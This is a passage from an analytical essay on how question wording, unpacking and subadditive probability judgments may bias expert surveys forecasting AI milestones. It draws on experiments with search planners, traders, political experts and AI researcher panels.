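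Hill's more experienced planners showed the effect too. He compared the 16 who had planned the most searches, 48 on average, with the other 16, who had planned three or four. The sum of the parts exceeded the whole by an average of 42 percentage points in the experienced group and 36 in the less experienced group. Eight of the experienced planners raised their overall figure after unpacking, compared with three of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with groups this small, a moderate benefit from experience could easily have gone undetected.

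Search teams already have software that corrects the totals when the probabilities of the parts are too high. Hill points out that the software can't correct a second effect, in which considering the parts changes a planner's opinion of the whole. The all-jobs question in the AI surveys could also produce this second effect, since respondents estimate dates for several individual occupations before they estimate one for all occupations.

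### Traders and bookmakers

Options traders price uncertain events all day and lose money when they get them wrong, so they have practice with betting odds that doctors and search planners may lack. In *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996) asked professional traders to price some prospects with known probabilities, like a lottery, and others whose payoffs depended on the future values of various stocks.

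The traders priced the first kind at expected value, which is the payoff multiplied by its probability. Their prices for the second kind were inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. An event added more to the price when it made a gain possible or certain than when it only made a possible gain more likely. For example, a trader might pay $30 for a ticket that pays $100 if a share ends the month between $50 and $60, and $30 for a similar ticket for $60 to $70. A ticket covering both ranges should then be worth about $60, but the trader might pay only $50.

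Fox and colleagues attribute this pattern to subadditive probability judgments. Poor arithmetic is an unlikely cause, because the same traders handled known probabilities correctly. They went wrong only when they had to supply the probabilities themselves, as forecasters of AI must. This evidence is less direct than the doctors' answers, because a price reflects attitudes to risk as well as beliefs. But Koehler and colleagues also cite the traders as experts whose probabilities for exclusive outcomes add up to more than 1.

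Bookmakers' odds, which Ayton examined in 1997, are harder to interpret. The probabilities they imply always sum to more than 1, because the excess gives the bookmaker a profit. If the odds on a football match imply a 50% chance of a home win, 30% for a draw and 28% for an away win, the extra 8% is the bookmaker's margin. We can't infer from it what the bookmaker believes.

A better test is whether the margin grows when the bookmaker divides the same match into more outcomes, such as exact scores. Support theory predicts that it would, but the margin could also grow because the bookmaker needs protection against customers who know more about one particular outcome. Even if unpacking does explain the growth, the customers may be the ones who are biased, because a bookmaker with coherent beliefs can charge more for specific bets if he knows that people overvalue them. The excess in bookmakers'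 odds is therefore weak evidence that bookmakers themselves judge probabilities subadditively.

### Political experts and the future of Canada

The experts whose task most resembled forecasting AI took part in Philip Tetlock's study of political judgment, which ran for almost 20 years. They typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience in their field. Most of the study used simple questions with three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose power, keep it or grow stronger. Tetlock also gave some of the experts scenario exercises, in which they divided the future into many branches and judged each one. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of Tetlock's book, gives the figures for an exercise on whether Canada would break up, which Tetlock ran around the time of a Quebec independence referendum.

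The experts first answered the basic question, and their probabilities summed to 1.0, as they should. They then judged more detailed scenarios that combined the separatist party's success or failure at elections, the result of a referendum, the state of the economy and how bitter the dispute became. The probabilities of these scenarios summed to 1.58 on average. Because the same experts made both sets of judgments, they were contradicting themselves, as Hill's planners did.

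Tetlock sorted experts by how they thought, using Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs and foxes. Hedgehogs apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes draw on many smaller ideas, change their minds more readily and are more likely to see the case for opposing outcomes. In the rest of the study, foxes were the better forecasters. When events surprised them, they changed their opinions by 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. In the Canadian exercise, however, the foxes' probabilities summed to 2.09, far above the overall average. If the two groups were the same size, the hedgehogs' average would have been only about 1.07.

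The foxes probably went wrong because they are good at imagining how events could happen. A fox who reads about a bitter dispute during a recession can think of reasons why it might happen, and can do the same for each of the other branches. This resembles the enhancement effect, in which evidence that makes every hypothesis look stronger also raises the total. Hedgehogs can quickly reject most of the branches because they don't fit the big idea, so a total close to 1 can come from a closed mind as well as from good judgment.

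Scaling the probabilities down until they sum to 1 makes them coherent, but it doesn't recover the original forecast. Suppose an expert first gives Canada a 20% chance of breaking up, then assigns a total of 60% to the scenarios where it breaks up and 100% to those where it stays together. Dividing everything by 1.6 gives a 37.5% chance of a break-up, almost twice the original figure. Foxes who rescaled their answers tended not to return to their earlier forecasts, and Collins reports that their accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

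In a later forecasting tournament, which also involved Tetlock, the organisers tried to correct this with training. They taught some participants to imagine more possible futures and use decision trees, and warned them against giving probabilities that add up to more than 1.

Specialists forecasting Canada's future in those years, like specialists forecasting AI, were judging an event with no close precedent, where many routes lead to each outcome and each route makes a plausible story. But respondents to AI surveys rarely have to judge every branch of a future, so their answers are unlikely to be inflated by anything close to 58%. The Canadian exercise is better evidence that expertise and an open mind offer little protection against unpacking effects than it is of how large those effects are in AI surveys.

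### Have the results held up?

No meta-analysis appears to combine these experiments. The ones with mechanics, doctors, traders and search planners were published between 1978 and 2012, mostly before psychologists routinely registered their hypotheses and analysis plans in advance. The samples were small, and journals tend to publish results that confirm an interesting theory, so the published effects are probably somewhat larger than the true ones. More recent research seems to have focused on explaining or using unpacking effects, and large replications with professionals are hard to find.

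Separate teams got results in the same direction using different professions, questions and methods. The main caveat comes from six studies in *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011), which found that unpacking can often make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have the details in mind. Experts may well have them in mind. Subadditivity among professionals therefore looks well established, but the size of the effect, and even its direction for a particular question, is much less certain.

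### Changes in odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing these experiments, because a probability of 90% has less room to rise than one of 20%. Odds avoid this problem, and they also have a simple meaning in support theory. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, which according to the theory is the ratio of the two supports:

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{1-P(A,B)}=\frac{s(A)}{s(B)}$$

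If unpacking a hypothesis doubles its support and does not change the alternative's support, its odds double, whatever the starting probability. A probability of 10% becomes 18%, and one of 50% becomes 67%.

The table gives the change in odds for the experiments that report both a packed and an unpacked figure. These changes are calculated from average probabilities, so they can differ from the change in a typical person's odds.

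| Experiment | Who judged the two versions | Packed | Unpacked | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischhoff and colleagues: causes other than battery, fuel system and engine | Different people | 22% | 44% | 2.8 |
| Redelmeier and colleagues: diagnoses missing from the short list | Different people | 50% | 69% | 2.2 |
| Hill: hunter outside the area, sum of five routes | Same people | 19% | 72% | 11 |
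| Hill: hunter outside the area, judged again as a whole | Same people | 19% | 22% | 1.2 |
| Hill: hunter inside the area, judged again as a whole | Same people | 81% | 85% | 1.3 |

The factor of 11 is an outlier. Some planners gave the routes totals above 100%, which pulled up the average. A total above 100% has no meaningful odds, so the table omits the 107% for the segments.

The heart attack experiment has no packed figure to compare with, but dividing each of the four averages by 1.64 gives a coherent set of probabilities. Compared with those, judging an outcome on its own multiplied its odds by between 1.7 (dying in hospital) and 3.1 (living more than ten years). The auditors' odds must have more than doubled, because doubling a probability always more than doubles its odds. In the natural-causes experiment, the odds increased by a factor of about 2.

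Most of the factors of 2 or 3 come from experiments in which people gave each part a separate number. Hill's factors of 1.2 and 1.3 are for people who considered the parts and then gave a single number for the whole. Similarly, in the experiment with Greg, listing the other three majors without asking for separate judgments of them changed the average odds by a factor of about 1.2. The brain scan experiment is a partial exception, since the odds of ordering the scan were 1.9 times as high among students who read a longer list. But that figure is based on how many students chose to order the scan, and a small change in their beliefs could have pushed many of them over the threshold for doing so.

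Respondents to an AI survey give one number per milestone, and nobody adds up their answers for separate tasks or occupations to get the headline date. The smaller factors are therefore a better guide to how much a change in wording could shift a forecast. Multiplying the odds by 1.25 would raise a 30% chance of a milestone within 20 years to 35%. Multiplying them by 2.5 would raise it to 52%, so the year in which the chance reaches 50% would fall within those 20 years.

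## When does unpacking fail, and what else could explain subadditivity?

Unpacking an event into examples can lower its judged probability, although support theory predicts that it will raise the probability or leave it unchanged. *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski, 2001) describes a 1999 experiment in which students gave "death from asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" a lower probability than "death from a natural cause", even though the two phrases cover the same deaths.

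Results like this show that unpacking doesn't always work as the theory predicts. Another problem is that several other theories can explain subadditivity without assuming that a description changes anyone's view of the evidence.

### Weak examples

In 2004, Sloman and colleagues reported that listing typical parts of a category barely changed probability judgments, while listing untypical parts lowered them. Someone who reads "natural cause" of death probably already thinks of cancer and heart disease, so naming those two would add little. Asthma and the flu cause only a small share of natural deaths, so naming them makes the reader judge causes that seem unlikely to kill anyone in particular.

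Hadjichristidis and colleagues tested the idea on 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States. One question described Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets, as opposed to loving all pets. A second version asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", and a third about "horses or some other types of pets". Hating tarantulas is more typical of a child than hating horses.

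Across seven such questions, the packed version averaged 56%, the version with a typical example 57%, and the version with an untypical example 45%. The untypical examples multiplied the odds by about 0.63, a bigger change than the factors of 1.2 or 1.3 in the experiments where people considered a list and then gave one number for the whole. Which examples are used may matter more than whether the description is unpacked.

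Two more groups spent a minute studying a list of words that included either "tarantulas" or "horses", supposedly for a later memory test, and then answered the packed question. Both groups averaged 55%. Having horses fresh in memory didn't lower the estimate unless they were also named in the question. This counts against the idea that listing examples in a question works mainly by reminding people of them.

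One possible explanation is that people sometimes average the support for the listed parts instead of adding it. Suppose the typical causes of an event have support of 8, the atypical ones have support of 2, and the alternative has support of 8. Someone who thinks only of the typical causes gives the packed event 8/(8+8), or 50%. If a list also includes the atypical causes, adding the support gives 10/(10+8), or 56%, but averaging it gives 5/(5+8), or 38%.

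Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite evidence for averaging from a 1999 study by Rottenstreich, Brenner and Sood, which described an outspoken, socially conscious woman called Linda. "Linda is a journalist" got more support than "Linda is a journalist or a realtor", although the second statement must be true whenever the first is. This didn't happen when the question was about a randomly selected American. People may average when they judge how well a person matches a stereotype, and add when they count cases or weigh reasons. Forecasts about AI seem to rest mostly on reasons, which would favour adding, but a respondent who judges how realistic an imagined future looks may be doing something closer to matching.

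Even within a single question, listing an event's possibilities doesn't reliably raise its judged probability. According to Hadjichristidis and colleagues, Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted this effect three times in their 1997 paper and found it twice. One of the successful tests compared "the trial will not result in a guilty verdict" with a version that named a not guilty verdict and a hung jury. Many people probably hadn't thought of a hung jury, so the list gave them something new and fairly plausible. This fits with Redden and Frederick's finding that unpacking often lowers the judged probability when people already have the details in mind.

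Part of the effect of weak examples may come from people misunderstanding the question. Someone who reads "asthma, the flu, or some other natural cause" might take it to mean only similar causes, such as bronchitis, and exclude cancer. Their lower estimate would then be reasonable for that narrower question. *The Role of Part-Set Cuing and Retrieval Induced Forgetting* (2007), a thesis from the University of Maryland, replicated the 2004 result, but the possibilities participants generated suggested that some had misread the question. In a further experiment, averaging seemed to explain the judgments better, and in a third, with small sets of possibilities, typicality made no difference.

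Hadjichristidis and colleagues tried to rule out misreading by stating the alternative in every question. The phrase "as opposed to loving all pets" leaves little doubt that hating any type of pet counts, but some students may still have skimmed past it. Listing weak examples in a survey question can lower the probability people give, and it's hard to tell from the answers alone whether they changed their minds about the event or about what the question meant.

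### Little evidence for either side

Experiments with weak examples challenge support theory's assumption about unpacking. Other experiments challenge its basic equation, which implies that the probabilities of two opposite statements sum to 1.

In 1999, Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked people about pairs of opposite statements for which they had little evidence either way. The average probabilities for the two statements summed to less than 1. For example, someone who has heard of neither of two rivers may see no reason to think the first is longer and give that a 40% chance. Someone asked whether the second is longer may also say 40%, for the same reason. When the researchers reminded people of the alternative, the sums rose to about 1.

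This is superadditivity, because the probability that one of the two statements is true is 1, which is more than the sum of their separate probabilities. People seem to notice the lack of evidence for the statement in front of them without noticing that its opposite has just as little. The original equation can't produce this because it uses only the ratio of support, so two statements with equal support each get 50%, even if that support is very low.

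In 2001, a team that included Osherson and Krantz found sums both above and below 1 for two-way questions, and revised the equation so that people could treat the focal hypothesis and its alternative differently. One way to write such an equation is:

$$P(A,B)=\frac{s(A)}{s(A)+v\,s(B)+K}$$

The weight *v* sets how much the alternative's support counts, and *K* is a fixed amount of doubt that counts against whichever hypothesis the question names. With *v* = 1 and *K* = 0, this is the original equation. If *v* is 0.8 and *K* is 1, two hypotheses with weak support of 2 each get 43.5%, and the judgments sum to 87%. With strong support of 10, each gets 52.6%, and they sum to 105%. The same person's judgments can therefore sum to less than 100% on an obscure question (superadditivity) and more than 100% on a familiar one (subadditivity).

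The revised equation predicted people's judgments more accurately than the original. This may be partly because it has more adjustable parameters, which can usually help an equation fit more patterns.

Questions about AI several decades ahead may resemble the one about the rivers. Nobody can count how often machines have taken over every task, and the arguments that they will do so within 50 years are about as speculative as those that they will take longer. Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving within 50 years, but would also have given it a 40% chance of taking longer. The first answer implies that the 50% year is more than 50 years away, and the second implies that it is sooner. The AI Impacts surveys ask only the first question, so weak evidence would make the forecast dates too late.

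This could also contribute to the lower probabilities that respondents gave in the fixed-years format, which asks for the chance of arrival by a named year. But AI researchers know their field, and many know strong arguments on both sides, which should push the sums above 1 instead. The effect may depend on the time horizon, with researchers too confident about the next ten years and not confident enough about the next fifty. No published survey seems to have asked AI researchers for both the chance that a milestone arrives by a certain year and the chance that it doesn't.

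### Random error

Subadditivity can also arise from judgments that are correct apart from random mistakes. In 2014, Costello and Watts proposed that people estimate a probability by recalling cases and counting how many fit the event, and that they misread each case with some probability *d*. If the true share of cases is *p*, the average estimate is:

$$(1-d)\,p+d\,(1-p)=(1-2d)\,p+d$$

Misreading cases as non-cases and non-cases as cases pulls estimates towards 50%, because the two kinds of mistake don't cancel out. When an event is rare, there are many more non-cases than cases to misread, so the estimate is too high on average. The reverse is true for common events, so their estimates are too low.

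Random errors can also produce subadditivity. Suppose an event has a probability of 40% and consists of four mutually exclusive parts with 10% each. If people misread one case in ten, they judge the whole event to be 42% likely on average and each part 18%, so the parts sum to 72%. With *n* parts and an error rate of *d*, the sum exceeds the judgment of the whole by (*n* − 1)*d*. The average judgments of an event and its complement still sum to 1, because errors that raise one lower the other by the same amount.

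Other researchers had reached similar conclusions. In 2007, Bearden, Wallsten and Fox proved that error that pulls answers towards the middle is enough to produce subadditivity. They also asked participants for the same probabilities repeatedly and found that variation in the participants' answers contributed to the effect. In 2012, Hilbert argued that noise in how people store and retrieve information could explain several biases, including subadditivity.

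Noise probably contributes to many of the results in the previous sections, but it can't explain all of them. Under the noise equation, the average judgments of four possibilities that cover everything sum to 1 + 2*d*. The highest sensible value of *d* is 0.5, at which people are guessing, so the total can't exceed 2. But in Koehler and colleagues' experiment, the four probabilities for the statistics student summed to 2.18.

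The physicians who judged the heart attack patient are another difficulty for this theory. They gave an average of 55% to his living between one and ten years, and 69% to his living longer. Noise that pulls estimates towards 50% can't lift them past it, and two exclusive outcomes can't both start above 50%. (The groups were small, however, so the 55% could be a matter of chance.)

Noise theories and support theory also make different predictions about wording. Under noise theories, a list that doesn't change which cases fit an event shouldn't change the average judgment, unless people make more mistakes with longer descriptions. In the experiment with Greg, listing the other three majors lowered the four probabilities. This fits support theory better, because both versions had the same four possibilities.

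In a forecast, this simple kind of noise would flatten the cumulative probability curve. With *d* at 0.1, a 10% chance becomes 18% and a 90% chance becomes 82%, but a 50% chance stays at 50%, so the milestone's 50% year would not change. Noise could therefore make experts' probabilities for particular years incoherent, but it would not explain why two milestones have very different dates. If a survey asks for the years directly, errors in recalling or estimating them could behave differently.

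*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveying the same panel repeatedly may help to separate real changes of opinion from noise. But repeated surveys wouldn't reveal an effect of wording if they all used the same wording.

### An even spread

In 2005, Fox and Clemen proposed that when people assign probabilities to a list of possibilities, they start from an even spread and then adjust too little for what they know. If a form lists three possibilities and asks for probabilities that sum to 100%, they would start with a third for each. Fox and Clemen called the result partition dependence, because the answer depends on how the question divides up the possibilities.

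Suppose someone believes an outcome has a 10% chance, but their answer falls halfway between 10% and an equal split across the possibilities listed on the form. They answer 30% if the form lists two possibilities, about 22% if it lists three, and about 13% if it lists six.

Redelmeier and colleagues' experiment with junior doctors fits this surprisingly well. The doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% on the list of three and 16% on the list of six, close to the 33% and 17% that an even split would give. But those with the short list gave "none of the above" 50%, so they weren't just dividing by three and must have known that this entry covered many possible diagnoses.

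Support theory also predicts that listing more diagnoses will take probability from gastroenteritis. The two explanations make different predictions when the added diagnosis is far-fetched. Adding "scurvy" to the doctors' list should matter little if they judge by support, because almost nothing about the patient points to it. If they start by spreading probability evenly across the list, scurvy should get a noticeable share, and every other diagnosis should lose some. The predictions also differ when the list appears inside one possibility. If doctors are asked whether a patient has "an infection, whether bacterial, viral or fungal" or something else, they still have only two probabilities to give, so partition dependence predicts no change, whereas support theory predicts a higher probability for infection.

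### Three scenarios for 2030

A survey question about AI has led to a dispute of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys 339 AI experts, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030 and asked respondents to divide 100% among the three scenarios. On average, the experts gave 28% to slow progress and 23% to rapid, which leaves 49% for moderate.

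Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and argued that a survey with no option for less progress would anchor respondents to high expectations.

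Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute that year, replied that the question asks which scenario matches reality *best*. The three options therefore cover everything, he argued, because the slow scenario would still be the best match if progress fell short of it. He also pointed out that other questions in the survey allowed very low forecasts, and that the experts gave the slow scenario only 28%, when they should have given it a higher probability if they thought even that scenario was ambitious. He later granted that the question could have been better phrased, perhaps with a fourth option for progress slower than in any of the three scenarios.

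Tereick is right about the logic of the question, but a set of options can cover everything and still bias the answers. Partition dependence occurs with complete sets, including the doctors' short list. Bouchard replied to the point about the 28% that results from one version can't show how people would have answered another, which also seems right. Experts could have given slow progress a low figure because they expect faster progress, or because two of the three boxes they had to fill were for faster progress.

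Bouchard's estimate of how ambitious the slow scenario is matters less to this argument. Murphy replied under the same post that some respondents thought the scenario had already come true. For software, at least, their view has turned out more accurate than Bouchard's.

There is another reason for caution about these percentages. Respondents had to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, which isn't the same as the probability of that scenario. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how the two can differ. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it by mistake otherwise. Their best prediction of the share is then:

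$$0.23\times 90\%+0.77\times 20\%\approx 36\%$$

Doubts about the panel's judgment tend to raise low figures, much as spreading probability evenly across the outcomes would. The institute corrected its report, which had presented the shares as probabilities, but defended the question because it could eventually score the answers.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the same three scenarios to other groups between October 2025 and February 2026.

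| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel (Murphy and colleagues) | 28% | 49% | 23% |
| Economists (Karger and colleagues) | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Forecasters with strong records (Karger and colleagues) | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| General public (Karger and colleagues) | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Even spread | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The answers vary too much between groups for people to have just split the probability equally among the three scenarios. But the rapid scenario gets at least 13% in every row, and we can't tell from the table whether it would get as much on a longer list.

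Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the respondents the fourth option that Tereick suggested. Coherent respondents would take its share entirely from "slow", which previously covered worlds with less progress. If "rapid" also lost several points, the wording would be affecting the answers. Partition dependence and support theory could both explain such a loss, so the experiment would also need a far-fetched option to distinguish them. Murphy wrote in November 2025 that the panel would include experiments on framing.

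The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) still used the scenarios in a survey from May and June 2026. It asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe if progress is slow, and again if progress is rapid. The median expert gave a 1% chance by 2050 in the slow scenario and 5% in the rapid one. Respondents didn't have to divide 100% among the scenarios to answer this question, so the missing fourth option can't have distorted their answers in the same way.

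### More alternatives than people can keep in mind

A doctor who wonders whether a patient has bronchitis may compare it with asthma and emphysema, but not with every other cause of shortness of breath. In *Implications of Cognitive Load for Hypothesis Generation and Probability Judgment*, Sprenger, Dougherty and colleagues (2011) attribute subadditivity to this limit. In their account, a question prompts people to retrieve alternatives from long-term memory, but they compare the focal hypothesis only with those they can keep in mind at once.

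Suppose there are six equally likely causes. Someone who keeps all five alternatives in mind when judging each cause gives it a probability of one sixth, and the total is 100%. Someone who keeps only three alternatives in mind gives each cause a quarter, and the total is 150%. With only two alternatives in mind, each cause gets a third, and the total is 200%.

This account predicts that distracted people will be more subadditive, whereas the original support theory makes no prediction about distraction. In two experiments, Sprenger and colleagues found that dividing people's attention while they made a judgment increased subadditivity. In a third, people who were distracted while learning the information later gave higher probabilities, even though they could then concentrate fully. The number of alternatives they generated accounted for the whole difference. The researchers' computer model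 had not predicted that result.

The account uses support theory's own equation, so it is more a proposal about where support comes from than a competing theory. It seems incomplete, however, because subadditivity also occurs when there is little to remember. The instructions in the experiment with Greg named all four majors, but if the majors were equally plausible, the total of 1.63 would mean that people compared each one with only about one and a half of the other three.

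If memory limits affect AI forecasts, respondents in a hurry should think of fewer obstacles to a milestone and forecast earlier dates. Researchers could look for this in a survey that recorded how long people took, though careful and careless respondents may differ in other ways.

### The list as a hint

Survey respondents may take the examples in a question as a hint about the answer, which is similar to Russo and Kolzow's credibility explanation for fault trees.

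Such an inference can be rational. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, then sees that the question mentions a particular way it could happen. If they believe the survey writers are twice as likely to mention it if the event is going to happen than if it isn't, their odds should double from 3:7 to 6:7, which is a probability of 46%. Under support theory, this would count as unpacking, but the respondent has only treated the question's wording as evidence.

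Telling respondents that a computer picked the examples at random would test whether they treat the examples as a clue to what the authors believe. If they do, the effect should disappear, because random examples carry no such information. If the list works by drawing attention to part of the event, a random list should work just as well. The AI Impacts surveys already draw each respondent's tasks at random from a fixed list. Telling respondents this would weaken any hint in the selection, although they could still infer something from what is on the full list.

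The experiment with pets offers some support for the hint explanation. Mentioning horses affected the answers when they were part of the question, but not when they were part of a supposed memory test, where the mention would have given the students no hint about what the experimenter meant. Hadjichristidis and colleagues accept that examples may suggest how broadly to read a category, but they reject the idea that the students were merely answering a different question, because every version stated the alternative.

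This explanation is harder to apply to Hill's search planners, who gave the five routes a total of 72% but then put the chance that the hunter had left the area at only 22%. If they had taken the list of routes as a strong hint that he had left, the second figure should have risen much more, so their high figures for the routes seem to have come from judging each one separately.

### Lightning and human extinction

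The largest wording effect in this area of forecasting has little to do with any of these explanations. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about existential risks, including AI. The median answer for the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, or 1 in 20, when the question asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller, when the question asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave the odds of some rare events, such as a lightning strike.

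The examples gave people reference points on a scale they rarely use. This isn't unpacking, because neither version listed different ways for humanity to die out, and being struck by lightning is neither a form of human extinction nor an alternative to it. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely may write 1% or 5% because those are small percentages. After seeing how unlikely a lightning strike is, the same person may decide that extinction is even less likely, and need odds of one in millions to express that.

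Unpacking is also an unlikely cause of the difference between the two answers about extinction, because the difference is so large. In the experiments with professionals, unpacking typically multiplied the odds by between 1.2 and 3. Here it would have to change them by a factor of nearly 800,000.

The two versions differed in both the examples and the answer format, so the medians alone can't show how much each contributed. Murphy called the result a problem of measuring very low probabilities, and distinguished it from the effects of how a question is phrased. Forecasts of AI milestones mostly lie between 10% and 90%, where such a shift has much less room. Reference points could still affect them. If a survey told respondents how many decades factories took to adopt electric motors, then asked when work would be automated, they might give later dates. Support theory wouldn't explain that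 change either, because electric motors are not part of the event respondents are judging.

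## Why are all jobs dated decades later than all tasks?

In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers first estimated when several single occupations would be automated, and then when all jobs would be. Support theory predicts a later date for all jobs than for all tasks. Unpacking an event into the ways it could happen usually raises its judged probability, but the listed occupations are all requirements for full automation, not different ways for it to happen.

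### Every job has to go

For all jobs to be automatable by 2060, machines must be able to do surgery by 2060, and AI research, and everything else people are paid for. If J₁ means "machines can do the first job by year *t*", and so on for *n* jobs, then:

$$\text{all jobs by } t \;=\; J_1 \text{ and } J_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } J_n$$

The opposite event needs only one job to hold out:

$$\text{not all jobs by } t \;=\; \text{not } J_1 \text{ or not } J_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or not } J_n$$

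Automating every job requires automating surgery, just as a rocket launch requires each of its requirements to be met. Automation is incomplete if surgery or any other job remains, so a list of jobs unpacks the alternative hypothesis, that some job has not yet been automated.

Naming hard jobs should therefore add support to the possibility that some jobs remain unautomated, lower the judged probability of full automation by any given year, and make the forecast date later. To make the date earlier, a list would have to describe different ways of reaching full automation, such as one general system that learns any job or many specialised machines that together cover all jobs.

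Support theory's inequality assumes that the parts can't happen together, but surgery and AI research could both still be unautomated in 2060. The probabilities of overlapping events can coherently add up to more than the probability that at least one of them happens, so a high total for separate jobs wouldn't show a mistake. One solution is to divide the possibility that some job remains unautomated according to which job will be automated last, such as surgery or AI research. These cases can't overlap, and the survey's question about the last occupation leads respondents to divide it this way. Either way, mentioning surgeons doesn't change what "all jobs" means, so it shouldn't change a coherent person's answer.

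A late date can also be coherent. Suppose ten jobs each have a 90% chance of being automatable by 2060. If the jobs are independent, the chance that all ten are automatable by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If a single breakthrough would automate them all, the chance is 90%. People may think of ten separate problems when they go through the jobs one by one, but of one invention when they read "high-level machine intelligence".

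Like the all-jobs milestone, the all-tasks milestone requires every one of its parts, and it presumably has many more of them. The word "every" therefore can't explain the gap by itself. Support theory can explain it only if the two groups saw the parts in different detail.

### What each group saw first

In the first two surveys, respondents answered the all-tasks question before they saw the narrower tasks. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (ESPAI stands for Expert Survey on Progress in AI) and the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* both put the all-tasks question in the first of seven blocks, right after the welcome page, and the narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, in the fifth. The only example the all-tasks group had seen before giving their estimates was serving on a jury, which was in the definition as something they were told to ignore. The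 all-jobs group saw the same example.

The all-jobs group also started in the first block, but their page was longer. They gave three estimates each for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation likely to be automated last and gave three estimates for it too. They had given 15 estimates about single jobs before they read the definition of full automation and gave their first estimate about all jobs.

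This is close to the experiment a support theorist would have designed. One group judged a packed alternative, "some task still resists automation", and the other judged an unpacked one. But some of the unpacked examples were weak. Respondents expected machines to be able to drive trucks and work in shops fairly soon, and weak examples like these can lower the judged probability of the event they illustrate. The last occupation doesn't have this problem, because respondents chose it for its difficulty.

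The 2023 survey is harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) mentions "some changes to the order and flow of the questions", so the all-tasks group may have dated four narrow tasks first. If they did, both groups saw examples, yet the dates for all tasks and all jobs were still 69 years apart. Unpacking alone could not explain that gap, so the choice of examples would have to matter.

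It might well matter, because most of the tasks were easy. Respondents gave 33 of the 39 at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. Someone who drew four tasks at random had about a 50% chance of getting none of the six harder ones. Such a person would have reached the all-tasks question after thinking about pop songs and computer games, while everyone in the other group had thought about surgery, AI research and the hardest job they could think of.

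The new order is probably not the main reason the all-tasks date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. The shift would fit with easy examples making the remaining tasks look easier, but OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, and the all-jobs date also moved earlier, by 48 years.

### How far could naming jobs move the date?

A simplified calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose that without any list, researchers would give both milestones a 50% chance within 24 years, the 2023 figure for all tasks. Suppose also that the chance follows an exponential curve, on which the probability that the milestone hasn't arrived halves every 24 years:

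$$F(t) = 1-2^{-t/24}$$

The odds of arrival by year *t* are then 2^(t/24) − 1. If naming hard jobs multiplies the support for "some job still resists" by *k* in every year, it divides those odds by *k*. The new 50% year is the one in which the original odds were *k* to 1:

$$t = 24\,\log_2(1+k)$$

| Support for "some job still resists" multiplied by | Years until a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 1 (no list) | 24 |
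| 1.25 | 28 |
| 2 | 38 |
| 3 | 48 |
| 5 | 62 |
| 14 | 94 |

The 2023 respondents put all jobs 93 years away. Reaching that date on this curve would require changing the odds by a factor of nearly 14. In the experiments with professionals, considering the parts before judging the whole changed the odds by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3, and adding up separate judgments changed them by a factor of 2 or 3. The smaller factors would move the date by about four years. A factor of 3 would move it by 24 years, about a third of the gap between tasks and jobs.

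The smaller factors come from Hill's search planners, whose task was probably the most like the survey. But the planners had already judged the whole once and may have wanted to stick to their first answer. The AI researchers had given no earlier answer about all jobs, so the list could have affected them more.

The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. On any curve, multiplying the support for the alternative by *k* moves the 50% year to the year in which the original curve reached *k*/(1+*k*), so a factor of 4 moves it to the original 80% year. The exponential curve reaches 80% after 56 years, but the aggregate forecast for all tasks in Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data reaches it after 87. On the aggregate curve, a factor of a little over 4 would produce the all-jobs date.

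That figure is probably too low. The aggregate forecast rises slowly partly because it averages people who disagree, whereas unpacking changes the judgments of individuals. A change in wording can move a person's date less if they are more confident about when something will happen. For example, if a respondent gives a milestone a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 50, multiplying the support for the alternative by 9 would only move their 50% year from 20 years away to 50.

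Part of the 93 years is also extrapolation. The fixed-years questions about jobs stopped at 50 years, so for half the respondents, any probability beyond that came from a fitted curve. The 10% dates avoid this problem because they fall within those 50 years. In 2023, the forecast reached 10% after 4 years for all tasks and after 14 years for all jobs. The exponential curve for all tasks is at 33% after 14 years, and lowering that to 10% means dividing the odds by about 4.5. Even without extrapolation, the gap is larger than the measured effects of unpacking would predict.

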